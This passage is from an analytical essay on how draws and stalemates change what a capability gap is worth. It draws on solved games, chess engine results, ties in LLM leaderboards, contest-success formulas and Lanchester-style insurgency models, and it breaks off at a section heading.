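Under every draw formula so far, A's chance of winning approaches 100% as A's strength grows without limit. In tic-tac-toe, a competent second player can always force a draw, however strong the opponent. The second player must answer a corner opening in the centre and a centre opening in a corner. After that, the second player has to block every line that is one move from completion and avoid positions that allow two such threats at once. For example, if the first player holds two opposite corners and the second holds the centre, the second must take a side square next, because taking a corner allows a double threat.

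A forced draw is one that a competent enough side can secure however strong its opponent is. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a child can learn all the safe replies in an afternoon. After that, even a superintelligent opponent cannot beat the child, who has an answer to every move. A theorem usually credited to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo covers all two-player games of limited length in which nothing is hidden and chance plays no part. In any such game, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. The theorem does not establish which is true of a given game, and for large games finding out takes an enormous computation.

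### How checkers and Othello were solved

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. They computed the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion positions, starting with one piece on the board and adding one at a time. They also searched forward from the opening until each line of play reached a position whose result they already knew.

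The forward search in the proof that checkers is a draw took about 10^14 steps, although the game has 5 × 10^20 possible positions. The search could be this small because a proof that a side can force at least a draw has to cover every move by the opponent but only one good reply to each. Most positions never arise if the defender sticks to those replies.

The proof gives a strategy that never loses with either colour. People had come close to this without a computer. Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest player ever, lost three games between 1950 and 1991.

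Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, showed that perfect play also leads to a draw in Othello, a disc-flipping game with about 10^28 possible positions. He listed the nearly three million distinct positions with 50 empty squares, ten moves into the game, and used a strong Othello program to estimate who was winning in each. From these he picked 2,587 whose estimates, if correct, would together prove that the game is a draw. He checked these estimates by solving 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares on a supercomputer, and all were correct.

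Neither proof shows how to exploit a bad move. If the opponent blunders, Takizawa's program will still not lose, but it may miss the win. Holding a draw and winning are therefore separate skills, whereas the formulas in the previous sections represent both with a single strength for each side.

### Chess is probably a draw, but people lose it

Nobody had announced a solution of chess by early December 2026. Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, reported Musk's prediction that chess will be fully solved. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that chess has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions and expected it to stay unsolved for a long time without new technology. Takizawa thought chess might be the next major game to be solved, but that solving it might take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

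Most experts still believe that perfect play in chess ends in a draw, mainly because draws become more common as players get better. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) puts the draw rate at 65–75% among elite humans and 95% among top chess engines. The human rate is partly due to caution, since professionals often prefer a safe draw, but engines playing themselves show the same trend. In the forum thread *HERT book is drawish*, a user reported 500-game matches from a set of balanced openings. Version 11 of Stockfish, the leading engine, drew 71% of its games against itself, while version 16.1 drew 94%.

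In *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, Uski matched two later versions of Stockfish against each other without prepared openings. They drew 98 of 100 games with a minute each on the clock, and all 100 with two minutes each. Uski declared chess solved, but another user replied that even a 100% draw rate would not prove that perfect play is a draw. The two versions are also closely related and may miss the same winning ideas.

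Results from correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may consult engines, also suggest that a competent defender can force a draw. In the world championship finals and candidates' sections of 2010 to 2013, 82% of 1,512 games were draws. By 2019 the draw rate in top-level correspondence play had reached 97%.

A defender can force a draw only from a position that allows one, and even the chess engine Stockfish loses from a bad enough position. Engines draw so often from balanced openings that the organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship start the final from openings that favour one side, and the two engines take turns with the better side. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (My TCEC Experience, 2025) counted 36 wins for Stockfish, 21 for Leela Chess Zero and only 43 draws in the 2025 final. The African Chess Confederation, reporting on an earlier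 final, noted that some openings are so lopsided that both engines win when they have the better side.

The defender also has to be good enough to find the draw, and people usually aren't when they play strong engines. Lichess reported in *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* that Tang won one game and drew six against an early version of Leela, scoring 4 points out of 44. Engines have improved a great deal since then. In the forum thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and one of the original developers of the engine Komodo, expected that even a version of Leela trained to play without one of its knights would, if given all its pieces, win every game against any human, except perhaps for one draw in many thousands of games.

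Games in which the engine gives up a piece at the start are more informative, because the results are closer. Kaufman, in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, gave the results for a missing knight, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gave those for a missing rook:

| Leela starts without | Time per player | Opponents | Leela won | Drew | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
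| A knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Fabiano Caruana | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| A knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Players rated 2600–2800 on Lichess | 135 | 5 | 0 |
| A rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move (most games) | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| A rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 18 | 8 | 5 |

An extra knight or rook almost certainly wins with perfect play, so these players started with better than a drawn position and still lost most of their games. Caruana had drawn all twelve classical games of the 2018 world championship match against Magnus Carlsen. His record suggests that a long run of draws against an equal is weak evidence that the same defender could hold out against a much stronger opponent.

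More time helps human chess players a lot. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that when Leela played without a knight, the grandmaster Awonder Liang drew four and lost six of ten blitz games (three minutes plus two seconds a move), but won one and drew three of four slower games. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin then beat it over eight games at classical speed, as Kaufman acknowledged. From the rook games, the Leela team estimated that moving from blitz to classical speed improves human play by about 600 rating points, which on the usual scale is about a 32-fold difference in strength. So a defender's competence depends partly on how quickly the attacker can force decisions.

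### A ceiling on the stronger side's chance

Suppose that a contest can arise in many different situations, and that B can hold a share g of them. That means B has a safe reply to anything A might do and would find it. A can win only in the remaining situations, so

A's chance ≤ 1 − g

If g is 0.4, A can win at most 60% of contests, however large R is. If the ratio form applies whenever B cannot hold, A wins 45% of all contests at R = 3 and 59.4% at R = 99.

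Each situation in the share has to be weighted by how often it comes up. If A can choose where and when to fight, for example by marching around a fortress, the ceiling disappears unless B can hold every situation, because A will pick one that B cannot hold.

The ceiling on A's chance of winning depends on B's absolute competence, that is, on whether B has a safe reply to everything A does. If both sides become ten times as capable, R stays the same, but B will probably hold more situations, so the ceiling falls. The two Stockfish tests fit this. The engine played its equal in both, so R was 1, yet the draw rate rose from 71% to 94% as the engine improved. The formula with the termination constant implies that the draw rate should fall as both sides improve.

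A's strength also matters if B can make mistakes. Suppose a game contains 40 moves at which B could make a losing mistake, and B goes wrong at each with the same probability. B survives 96% of games if that probability is 0.1%, 67% if it is 1%, and only 13% if it is 5%. A stronger opponent can raise the probability by steering towards positions that B finds difficult, as engines do against grandmasters. A's skill stops mattering only when B knows a safe reply in every position. Draw rates between equals, including the 94% for Stockfish 16.1, are therefore upper estimates of g, because a better opponent might win some of those games.

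### What ties reveal about the two sides

Glickman estimated how much draws increase with player strength by fitting his model to 24,888 games from the US Chess Opens of 2006 to 2019. Ignoring the advantage of moving first, two equal players rated about 1500 draw 24% of their games. He gives 49% for two equal players rated about 350 points higher, but this appears to be a mistake, because his calculation leaves the players' strength out of the formula. Including it gives 28%.

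The corrected rise in draws with player strength is modest, and the model probably understates draws between top players. It predicts a 38% chance of a draw between two players rated 2500, but 55% of roughly 22,000 published games between players rated at least 2500 in 1999–2002 were draws. Glickman notes that a straight-line relationship between strength and draws may be too simple.

On the Arena platform, which ranks AI language models, a user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and either picks the better one or declares a tie. Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a tie as a sign of equal ability and move the two models' ratings closer together. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) applies Davidson's formula and the victory-margin formula, both of which make ties most likely between equally strong models.

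In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the ratings so far to predict each result in three sets of votes, 30–40% of which were ties. Their predictions were about 1–3% better (in relative terms) when they ignored ties in updating the ratings, even though they were still predicting ties. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made no difference.

The language model GPT-4.1 graded the difficulty and subjectivity of the questions in 3,000 votes. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect, except that ties were 4–11% rarer among the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps.

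Ties on easy questions resemble forced draws, because a stronger model cannot do noticeably better than a complete and correct answer from a weaker one. If the weaker model gives such an answer on a share g of questions, the stronger model cannot win more than 1 − g of the votes, however capable it becomes, unless users judge on something else, such as style.

On hard questions there may be no winner because both models fail. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that 18.7% of Arena votes were ties and another 17.0% were for a separate "both are bad" option. When both models fail, the weaker one has not forced a draw, and a better opponent would win. A wider capability gap can therefore remove these draws, but not draws in which the weaker side has already done everything the task requires.

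Papers differ in how they handle ties and "both bad" votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each model and discards "both bad" votes. *DualEval* (2026), a method that rates models and questions together, discards ties but counts a "both bad" vote as evidence that both models failed the question.

Some ties reflect only coarse measurement. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a language model judge scored answers separately from 0 to 100, and 59.8% of pairs tied. When the judge compared the answers directly, only 3.9% tied. Among pairs that had tied on separate scores even though one answer was better, the direct comparison picked the better answer 78.5% of the time. So before we take a high draw rate as evidence of a ceiling, we need to know whether the two sides performed equally well or the judge failed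 to distinguish them.

### How far the analogy reaches

The rules of a board game are fixed, so a proof can cover every possible move. In a real conflict, the attacker can do something nobody had thought of. Armies have lost strong positions to weapons and routes they had not planned for. A more capable side will probably be better at finding such moves, so as A's capability grows, the share g that B holds today can shrink, which raises the ceiling.

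Games have rules that end them. Tic-tac-toe stops after at most nine moves, and a chess player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) shows that this repetition rule does not affect the result of perfect play, because a player who could force a win without the rule could also force one with it. But a fallible defender benefits from any rule that ends the contest sooner, because each further move is another chance to make a mistake. Wars have no such rules, so the defender has to keep finding safe replies for as long as the attacker keeps trying.

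When the sides cannot see each other's moves, a defender can usually guarantee only an average result over many contests, not a draw in each one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random cannot be exploited by any opponent, but still loses a third of the games on average. An average result offers little protection if a single loss is final.

Recent results in Stratego, a board game in which each player's pieces are hidden from the other, show that secrecy does not protect a weaker player. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) describes Ataraxos, an AI system that beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to one, with four draws. Ataraxos uses a second neural network to estimate what the hidden pieces are. We cannot tell from the match how much the hidden information mattered, since people also lose to engines in chess, where all the pieces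 are visible.

The analogy works best where mathematics or physics fixes the rules. If two people encrypt a message with a random key that is as long as the message, kept secret and never reused, no amount of intelligence or computing power will recover the text from the encrypted version. This guarantee is as firm as the draw in tic-tac-toe, and it protects a weak side against a far stronger one. But it covers only the intercepted message, so the stronger side can still steal the key or bribe whoever holds it.

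## How draws change what a capability gap is worth

In the ratio form, a side ten times as strong as its rival wins 91% of contests. If contests can also end in a draw, the same lead is worth less, and how much less depends on what produces the draws. To compare the formulas, we set each one so that two equal sides draw half of their contests. This requires a termination constant of s = 2 when B's strength is 1, a margin of c = 3 in Jia's formula, k = 2 fronts in the formula of Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak, or v = 2 in Davidson's. For forced draws, suppose that B can force a draw in half of all situations (g = 0.5) however strong A is, and that the ratio form applies to the other half.

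A draw rate of one half is arbitrary. It is higher than in soccer, where the estimates imply that equal teams draw about 30% of the time, and lower than in top-level chess.

### The same lead under six formulas

Each cell gives the percentage of contests that A wins, that end in a draw, and that B wins.

| Formula | R = 1 | R = 10 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, no draws | 50 / 0 / 50 | 90.9 / 0 / 9.1 | 99.0 / 0 / 1.0 |
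| Termination constant | 25 / 50 / 25 | 76.9 / 15.4 / 7.7 | 97.1 / 1.9 / 1.0 |
| Victory margin | 25 / 50 / 25 | 76.9 / 19.9 / 3.2 | 97.1 / 2.6 / 0.3 |
| Two fronts | 25 / 50 / 25 | 82.6 / 16.5 / 0.8 | 98.0 / 2.0 / 0.01 |
| Davidson | 25 / 50 / 25 | 57.7 / 36.5 / 5.8 | 82.6 / 16.5 / 0.8 |
| Ceiling (forced draws) | 25 / 50 / 25 | 45.5 / 50 / 4.5 | 49.5 / 50 / 0.5 |

At R = 10, draws lower A's chance of winning by 8 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model. At R = 100, the models with a constant, a margin or two fronts give A almost the same chance as the ratio form does, but Davidson's formula gives A 83% and the model with a ceiling gives less than 50%.

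The difference comes from how fast draws become rarer as R grows. For large R, the chance that A fails to win, by drawing or losing, is roughly 1/R in the ratio form, 2/R on two fronts, and 3/R with the constant or the margin. Draws therefore multiply A's chance of failure by only two or three, and making A ten times stronger still makes failure about ten times rarer. In Davidson's formula the chance of failure is roughly 2/√R, so A has to become a hundred times stronger to make failure ten times rarer. Under a ceiling, the chance of failure never falls below g.

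### How large a lead A needs

We can also calculate the strength ratio A needs to reach a target probability. The last column gives the ratio at which A has a 90% chance of winning or drawing.

| Formula | A wins 50% | A wins 90% | A wins 99% | A avoids defeat 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, no draws | 1 | 9 | 99 | 9 |
| Termination constant | 3 | 27 | 297 | 7 |
| Victory margin | 3 | 27 | 297 | 3 |
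| Two fronts | 2.4 | 18.5 | 198 | 2.2 |
| Davidson | 5.8 | 342 | 39,400 | 4.7 |
| Ceiling | never | never | never | 4 |

With a margin of 3, A needs three times whatever ratio would have been enough without draws. On two fronts, A has to prevail on each front 94.9% of the time to prevail on both 90% of the time, and that takes a ratio of 18.5. Davidson's 342 is 18.5 squared. When v = 2, the weights R, 1 and 2√R add up to (√R + 1)², so A's chance of winning is

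(√R / (√R + 1))²

which is the two-front formula with √R in place of R.

If equal sides draw 30% of the time, as in soccer, instead of half the time, A needs a ratio of about 17 with the constant or the margin, 14 with several fronts and 76 under Davidson's formula to have a 90% chance of winning. All the requirements are lower, but the order of the formulas stays the same.

The ratio of 27 for the termination constant holds only if A gets its lead by growing stronger while B's strength stays at 1. If both sides are ten times stronger and s is still 2, a ratio of 10.8 is enough. If A's strength stays at 1 and B grows weaker, A's chance of winning stays below one third, however weak B becomes. So in contests that can be cut short, A's chance of winning depends on more than the ratio of strengths.

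Draws that A cannot prevent at any strength matter even when they are rare. If B can force a draw in 5% of situations, A needs a capability ratio of 18 for a 90% chance of winning, twice the ratio it would need without draws. If B can force a draw in 10% of situations, no ratio is enough.

The capability ratios needed to reach these strength ratios depend on the decisiveness exponent m. With m = 0.5, a strength ratio of 9 requires 81 times the rival's capability, and a ratio of 27 requires 729 times. With m = 2, the same ratios require only 3 and 5.2 times. Uncertainty about m can therefore matter more than whether draws are possible.

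### Winning and not losing

Without draws, A avoids defeat only by winning, so a ratio of 9 gives it a 90% chance of both. Under every draw formula in the table, A needs a higher ratio to win and a lower ratio to avoid defeat. With a margin of 3, for example, a ratio of 3 gives A a 90% chance of avoiding defeat but only a 50% chance of winning, because 40% of contests are draws.

When R = 100, B wins fewer than one contest in 100 under Davidson's formula but avoids defeat in about one in six. Under the ceiling, B wins one in 200 and avoids defeat in half. Evidence that a weaker side cannot win, such as an inability to invade or to match its rival's weapons, therefore does not show whether it will be defeated.

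Draws help a weak side that wants to survive but hurt one that wants to win. At R = 10, moving from the ratio form to two fronts raises B's chance of avoiding defeat from 9% to 17%, but cuts its chance of winning from 9% to less than 1%. How much B gains depends on what a draw involves, since a contest without a winner can ruin both sides.

### What an average score hides

In chess tournaments, a player's expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. An expected score of 0.75 can mean that player A wins 75% of contests and player B wins 25%, or that A wins half, the other half are drawn, and B never wins.

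If A's score S is at least one half, A's chance of winning can be anything from 2S − 1 to S, depending on how often they draw. A score of 0.9 can mean that A wins 80% to 90% of the time, and a score of 0.99 that A wins 98% to 99% of the time. The range is wider when the contest is less one-sided.

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess in the late 1950s, uses this score. It predicts a player's score with the ratio form and counts a draw as half a win, but it has no formula for the chance of a draw. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, found the draw model consistent with Elo's rating updates. In that model, each player's chance of winning is the square of their expected score, and the remaining probability is the chance of a draw. With a score of 0.75, A wins 56% of games, draws 37.5% and loses 6%.

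This is the two-front formula, and its expected score is always R / (R + 1), the same as in the ratio form. We therefore cannot tell from average scores alone whether a contest never ends in a draw or equal sides draw half the time. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.91 but, under Elo's implicit model, only an 83% chance of winning.

The implied draw rate of one half is too high for soccer, and Szczecinski and Djebbi got better predictions of English Premier League matches from Davidson's formula with v at 0.7 or 1. They thought the rate too high for any competition that uses the system, but strong chess players were already drawing more than half of their games around 2000.

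Counting a draw as half a win is a convention. Soccer leagues give three points for a win and one for a draw, so they count a draw as a third of a win. In a war, a draw may be worth nearly as much as victory to a side that only wants to survive, and almost nothing to a side that set out to conquer.

### How to measure the lead

All these figures assume that R is known. In practice, we have to estimate it from each side's resources or from the results of earlier contests.

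Jia and colleagues point out that researchers generally cannot observe effort, so studies of war have used casualties or troop numbers instead. Morale, intelligence and logistics also affect the outcome, but nobody has a good way to add them to a count of soldiers. Effort also responds to how the contest is going, as when a losing side calls up its reserves or gives up, so the resources each side has spent by the end are partly a consequence of the result they are supposed to explain. One basketball study dealt with this by excluding games in which a team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then often rest their best players.

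The R we infer from results depends on how we treat draws. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* gives the example of two players who score 48 and 24 points, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. If there were no draws, the better player won 48 games and lost 24, so R is 2. But 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws produce the same score. Davidson's formula infers R from the wins alone, so in this second case it gives R = 32/8 = 4. The paper treats this as undesirable and proposes a model in which the ratio of expected scores determines R, so R is 2 in both cases.

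When v = 2, the paper's model is the two-front formula, so an R of 4 in Davidson's formula describes the same players as an R of 2 on two fronts. Likewise, the 342 and the 18.5 in the table can describe the same contest. Davidson's formula requires a much larger lead in capability only if we know m independently of the formula, for example by measuring how troop numbers translate into strength.

Fitting the formulas to the same results at a modest lead and then extrapolating gives a fairer comparison. Suppose that equal sides draw half the time, and that a side with twice its rival's capability wins 44% of contests, draws 44% and loses 11%. The two-front formula gives these results with m = 1, and Davidson's gives them with m = 2. Both imply that A needs 18.5 times B's capability for a 90% chance of winning. The victory-margin formula comes close to them with m = 1.26 (44% wins, 43% draws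 and 12% losses), and it implies a required lead of 13.6 times. After fitting, the three formulas are much closer together than in the table.

The soccer estimates in *An Application of Contest Success Functions for Draws on European Soccer* imply that, on neutral ground, a team would need a line-up worth about 195 times its opponent's to have a 90% chance of winning under the several-fronts formula, and about 139 times under the victory-margin formula. A ratio form with m = 0.5 and no draws would require 81 times. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, since the more valuable line-up in a typical match was worth only about twice as much as the other. The gap between 139 and 195 gives some idea of the uncertainty.

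Very one-sided records are even less informative. If A has won every contest against B, R has no best estimate, because any increase in R makes A's perfect record more probable. The results then show only that R is large, and the formulas disagree most when R is large.

Forced draws make strength hard to measure for the opposite reason, because nobody wins often enough. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, reports that about 95% of games between top-rated players in the International Correspondence Chess Federation end in a draw. Under the federation's version of the Elo system, its best players' ratings stagnated, and in 2023 it adopted Glickman's system, in which the chance of a draw can rise with the players' average strength.

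Suppose the better of two players wins four games out of a hundred, loses one and draws 95. The score is 51.5 to 48.5, which gives R = 1.06, but the wins alone give R = 4. If the weaker player could hold a draw in 95% of games against anyone, even a perfect opponent would score no more than 52.5%. That is a lead of about 17 Elo points, although the difference in skill could be very large. A small gap in results is therefore weak evidence of a small gap in capability where forced draws are common.

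### Which formula to use

There is seldom enough data to show which formula suits a given kind of contest. Even among formulas without draws, Jia and colleagues find that the ratio form, Hirshleifer's difference formula and a similar formula based on the normal distribution are "practically indistinguishable". They cite two comparisons from the 1960s that reached opposite conclusions about which of two formulas fitted better, and a 1983 survey that concluded a proper test would need an unrealistic amount of data. In five of the seven leagues in the soccer study, about 1,300 to 1,750 matches were enough to reject the termination constant. But even the pooled data from more than 10,000 matches were not enough to choose between a margin and several fronts, and nobody has data on even a thousand comparable wars.

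When a conflict has no close precedents, we have to choose a formula based on how a draw would come about. A termination constant suits a conflict that outsiders are likely to interrupt, while a margin or several fronts suits one where the sides block each other. When fitted to the same results, these formulas usually differ by a modest factor in the lead that A needs, and in all of them a large enough lead makes victory almost certain.

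It matters more whether B can hold something that A cannot take at any level of strength. If it can, A's chance of winning has a ceiling that cannot be estimated from R. Results between evenly matched sides are also a poor guide, because half of the contests between equals end in a draw under both the ceiling and the victory margin in the table. Results under the two differ only when one side is much stronger, so the most useful evidence comes from very unequal contests in which the weaker side was trying not to lose.

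### When the stronger side picks the contest

One objection is that A can avoid contests in which draws are common by attacking somewhere else, waiting, or using a different weapon. If A had a strength ratio of 10 in every kind of contest in the table, it would choose the one without draws and win 91% of the time.

In computer chess, the choice of starting position can strongly affect results. In the 2025 championship final, lopsided openings brought draws down to 43 in 100 games, and the engines took turns on the better side. If the stronger engine could always choose an opening in its own favour, it would presumably win far more often.

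A's lead over B is unlikely to be the same in every kind of contest. If A is 100 times as strong as B in a contest on two fronts but only three times as strong in one without draws, it wins 98% of the time on two fronts and 75% of the time in the other. The contest that gives A the highest chance of winning may therefore be one in which equal sides often draw.

B can also influence the type of contest by refusing battle, retreating to a fortress or dragging out negotiations. If it mainly wants to survive, it will prefer contests that often end in a draw. At R = 10, B avoids defeat 9% of the time under the ratio form and 42% of the time under Davidson's formula. If each side chooses between these two contests half the time, A wins 74% overall.

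Contest theory gives little guidance on how such a struggle over the terms would go. In the models of contest design that Jia and colleagues survey, the person who awards the prize usually sets the rules, often to make the contestants work harder. In one of these models, the designer does best by giving extra weight to the side with less to gain, which keeps the contest close. A stronger side that set the rules would instead want to widen its advantage.

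A also has to know in advance which contests will be indecisive. In 1914 Germany attacked France through Belgium largely to avoid the fortresses on the French border, but within a few months both armies had dug in along a front that neither could break for years.

The objection is weakest when A wants a decisive result, not just a victory somewhere. A can choose where to begin, but it must eventually beat B wherever B still holds out, including the places that are hardest to take. Suppose B has ten strongholds, A has a 90% chance of taking each one, and a failed attack is final. If the attacks are independent, A takes all ten only about 35% of the time, whatever order it chooses. A's chances are much better if it can retry failed attacks, or if the fall of one stronghold weakens the others, as when the capture of a capital leads the remaining garrisons to surrender.

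## When a stalemate lasts and when it gives way

A draw often leaves both sides free to try again. An army whose offensive fails in the autumn can attack in the spring, and a besieger may come back the next year with bigger guns. A side's prospects then depend on the whole series of rounds, and a small chance of winning each round can add up to a near-certainty of eventual victory.

### Replaying the draws

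Suppose that every draw leads to another round on the same terms, until somebody wins. The draws then only postpone the result. A's eventual odds, meaning its chance of finally winning divided by B's, equal the ratio of their chances in a single round:

eventual odds = A's chance of winning a round / B's chance of winning a round

With the termination constant or Davidson's formula, the eventual odds are R, the same as in a contest without draws. On two fronts they are R², because the formula squares both sides' chances. With a victory margin they are

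R × (1 + cR) / (R + c)

which is more than R whenever A is the stronger side, and approaches cR when A is far stronger. At R = 10, B's chance of finally winning is 9% with the constant or Davidson's formula, 4% with a margin of 3, and 1% on two fronts.

Replayed draws give the weaker side, B, more time but never a better chance of winning, and under some formulas they reduce that chance. At R = 10 under Davidson's formula, B avoids defeat in 42% of single rounds, but in only 9% of contests where the sides replay every draw.

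Whether a forced draw lasts depends on what changes between rounds. Suppose that B can force a draw against any opponent in half of all situations. If each round brings a new situation, B will sooner or later face one in which it cannot force a draw, and the eventual odds are again R. If every round repeats a situation in which B can force a draw, such as defending a fortress that no army can storm, A never wins, however many times it tries.

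### How long the result takes

A side's decisive rate is its chance of winning outright per unit of time. Suppose A's rate is 9% a year and B's is 1%. Each year there is a 10% chance that one side wins, so 35% of such contests are still undecided after ten years and 0.5% after fifty. A eventually wins 90% of them.

The ratio of the two rates determines who is likely to win, and their sum determines how long the contest tends to last. If both rates were ten times lower, A would still win 90% of the time, but 61% of contests would be undecided after fifty years and 37% after a hundred. A capability gap can therefore make A very likely to win eventually but unlikely to win within fifty years.

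If the yearly chance of a result is constant and above zero, however low, every stalemate eventually ends. A stalemate can last forever only if that chance falls towards zero fast enough. If it starts at 10% and halves each year, 81% of contests are never decided. If it falls more slowly, to 5% in the second year, 3.3% in the third, 2.5% in the fourth and so on, every contest is eventually decided, although 59% are still open after a century.

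The age of a stalemate is some evidence of how likely it is to end. If half of all stalemates have a 10% chance of ending each year and the other half have a 1% chance, the second kind makes up 72% of those that survive ten years and 99% of those that survive fifty. An old stalemate is therefore more likely than a new one to survive the next year, provided the conditions behind it stay the same.

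### When one side grows during the stalemate

Conditions often do not stay the same. Take two equal sides, a victory margin of c = 3, one round a year, and an R that doubles every year because A is growing faster:

| Year | R | A has won | B has won | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| 3 | 4 | 58% | 34% | 8% |
| 4 | 8 | 64% | 34% | 2% |

Without growth, each side would have won 47% of contests after four rounds. With growth, B gets most of its victories in the first year and almost none after the second. If the sides did not fight until R reached 8, A would win about 95% of the time. A low rate of decisive rounds favors the side that is catching up, because it gives that side more time to pull ahead before a decisive round comes.

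If both sides grow at the same pace, R does not change, so in models with a margin or several fronts they draw as often as before. In models with the termination constant, a stalemate becomes more likely to break as both sides grow, while in a contest like chess it becomes more stable.

### Replacing losses

The original Lanchester equations give neither army any replacements, so if the sides keep fighting, at least one runs out of soldiers. A deadlock in this model therefore ends in mutual destruction. The clearest example has three armies, each free to divide its fire between the other two. If each wants to maximise its own survivors minus its enemies', either one army can beat the other two combined or all three destroy each other, according to work that Kress (2020) summarises in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*.

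A stalemate can last through fighting only if the sides replace their losses as fast as they occur. Suppose that B recruits 100 fighters a month and A kills 5% of B's fighters each month. With 10,000 fighters, B loses 500 a month and shrinks, while with 500 fighters it loses 25 and grows. Its force settles at 2,000, where losses and recruits are both 100, and returns there after any setback. If A doubles its killing rate to 10%, B's force settles at 1,000.

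If A instead kills 150 fighters a month, however few are left, B's 10,000 fighters are gone in under 17 years. B survives in the first case because A's fire becomes less effective as targets become scarce. A stable stalemate needs this kind of feedback, in which B recruits more fighters than it loses when it is small and fewer than it loses when it is large.

### An insurgency that force contains but does not end

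*Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard* (Kress and Szechtman, 2009) models a feedback that can arise when insurgents hide among civilians. Some of the government's fire follows good intelligence and hits insurgents. The rest falls at random on the population and mostly kills civilians, whose deaths bring the insurgency new recruits.

Let x be the insurgents' share of the population, μ the share of government fire that follows good intelligence (target information), and θ the number of recruits that each civilian death produces. For every person the government kills, on average

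insurgents killed = μ + (1 − μ)x

civilians killed = (1 − μ)(1 − x)

change in the number of insurgents = θ × civilians killed − insurgents killed

The change is zero when

x = 1 − 1 / ((1 − μ)(1 + θ))

Suppose each civilian death produces one recruit and 49% of the fire follows good intelligence. The formula then gives an x of about 2%. Of every 100 people the government kills, 49 are insurgents it had located. Of the 51 who die at random, one is an insurgent and 50 are civilians. Fifty recruits therefore replace the 50 insurgents who die. If the insurgents' share rises above 2%, random fire hits more of them and fewer civilians, so the insurgency shrinks, while below 2% it grows.

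The formula does not include the size of the government's force. A government with twice as many soldiers reaches the same level sooner, and then kills twice as many insurgents and civilians every month to stay there.

Whether the government can sustain the stalemate depends on whether it can replace the soldiers it loses. In a population of one million, 2% is about 20,000 insurgents. If every 100 of them kill one soldier a month, the government loses 200 soldiers a month. If it can send 300 replacements a month, its army grows indefinitely while the insurgency stays the same size. If it can send only 150, its army shrinks until the insurgents win.

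This stalemate exists only if target information is below θ / (1 + θ), which is 50% when each civilian death produces one recruit. Above that threshold there is no stable level, and the war has a winner. The government destroys the insurgency if it starts small enough, and otherwise the insurgents destroy the government's force first. Below the threshold, the level is very sensitive to intelligence. If target information falls from 49% to 40%, the insurgency settles at 17% of the population instead of 2%. (The model also treats the population as vast and constant, which is hard to believe at 17%.)

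Because a few fighters may reveal little, Kress and Szechtman also considered target information that gets worse as the insurgents become fewer. In that case, force alone never eradicates the insurgency, however many soldiers the government has, because when few insurgents are left, the government's fire hits mostly civilians and recruitment picks up again. This result depends on intelligence becoming very poor at the end, so it would not apply to a government that could still find the last few cells.

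Kress's review also covers a government that sends more reinforcements when there are more insurgents. According to the review, if the government does this fast enough, its army keeps growing and the insurgents perish, but a huge number of civilians die. With constant target information, though, this follows from the equations only above the threshold. Below it, sending soldiers faster protects the government from defeat but leaves the insurgency at the same level, because the size of the army still cancels out.

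The cancellation depends on recruits rising in exact proportion to civilian deaths. *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki, 2025) replaces this proportional relationship with curves. In one, civilian harm provokes little reaction until it passes a threshold, after which recruitment rises sharply and then levels off. In another, recruitment peaks and then declines, because the insurgents run short of resources or the affected communities turn against them. An insurgency can then have more than one stable level, and a government can lose the war by using more firepower. Suppose 50 civilian deaths a month produce 20 recruits but 100 deaths produce 150. A government that kills 50 insurgents and 50 civilians a month shrinks the insurgency by 30 a month. If it doubles its fire, it kills 100 insurgents a month but 150 join, so the insurgency grows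 by 50.

How strongly civilian deaths drive recruitment is an empirical question. Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki warn against relying on this link without data and point to research on American drone strikes in Pakistan. The original model leaves out foreign recruits and those who join for pay or out of conviction.

*Mathematical Model Shows Why Defeating Insurgent Groups Like Taliban is So Difficult* (2009), a press release from INFORMS, the professional society that published the model, gave the Taliban as an example. The United States and its allies held off the Taliban for another twelve years without destroying it. In August 2021, as the last American troops were leaving, the Taliban took Kabul. This looks like the model's containment failing when reinforcements stop, although much of the Afghan army surrendered or went home, which the equations don't account for.

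### Battles that move a front back and forth

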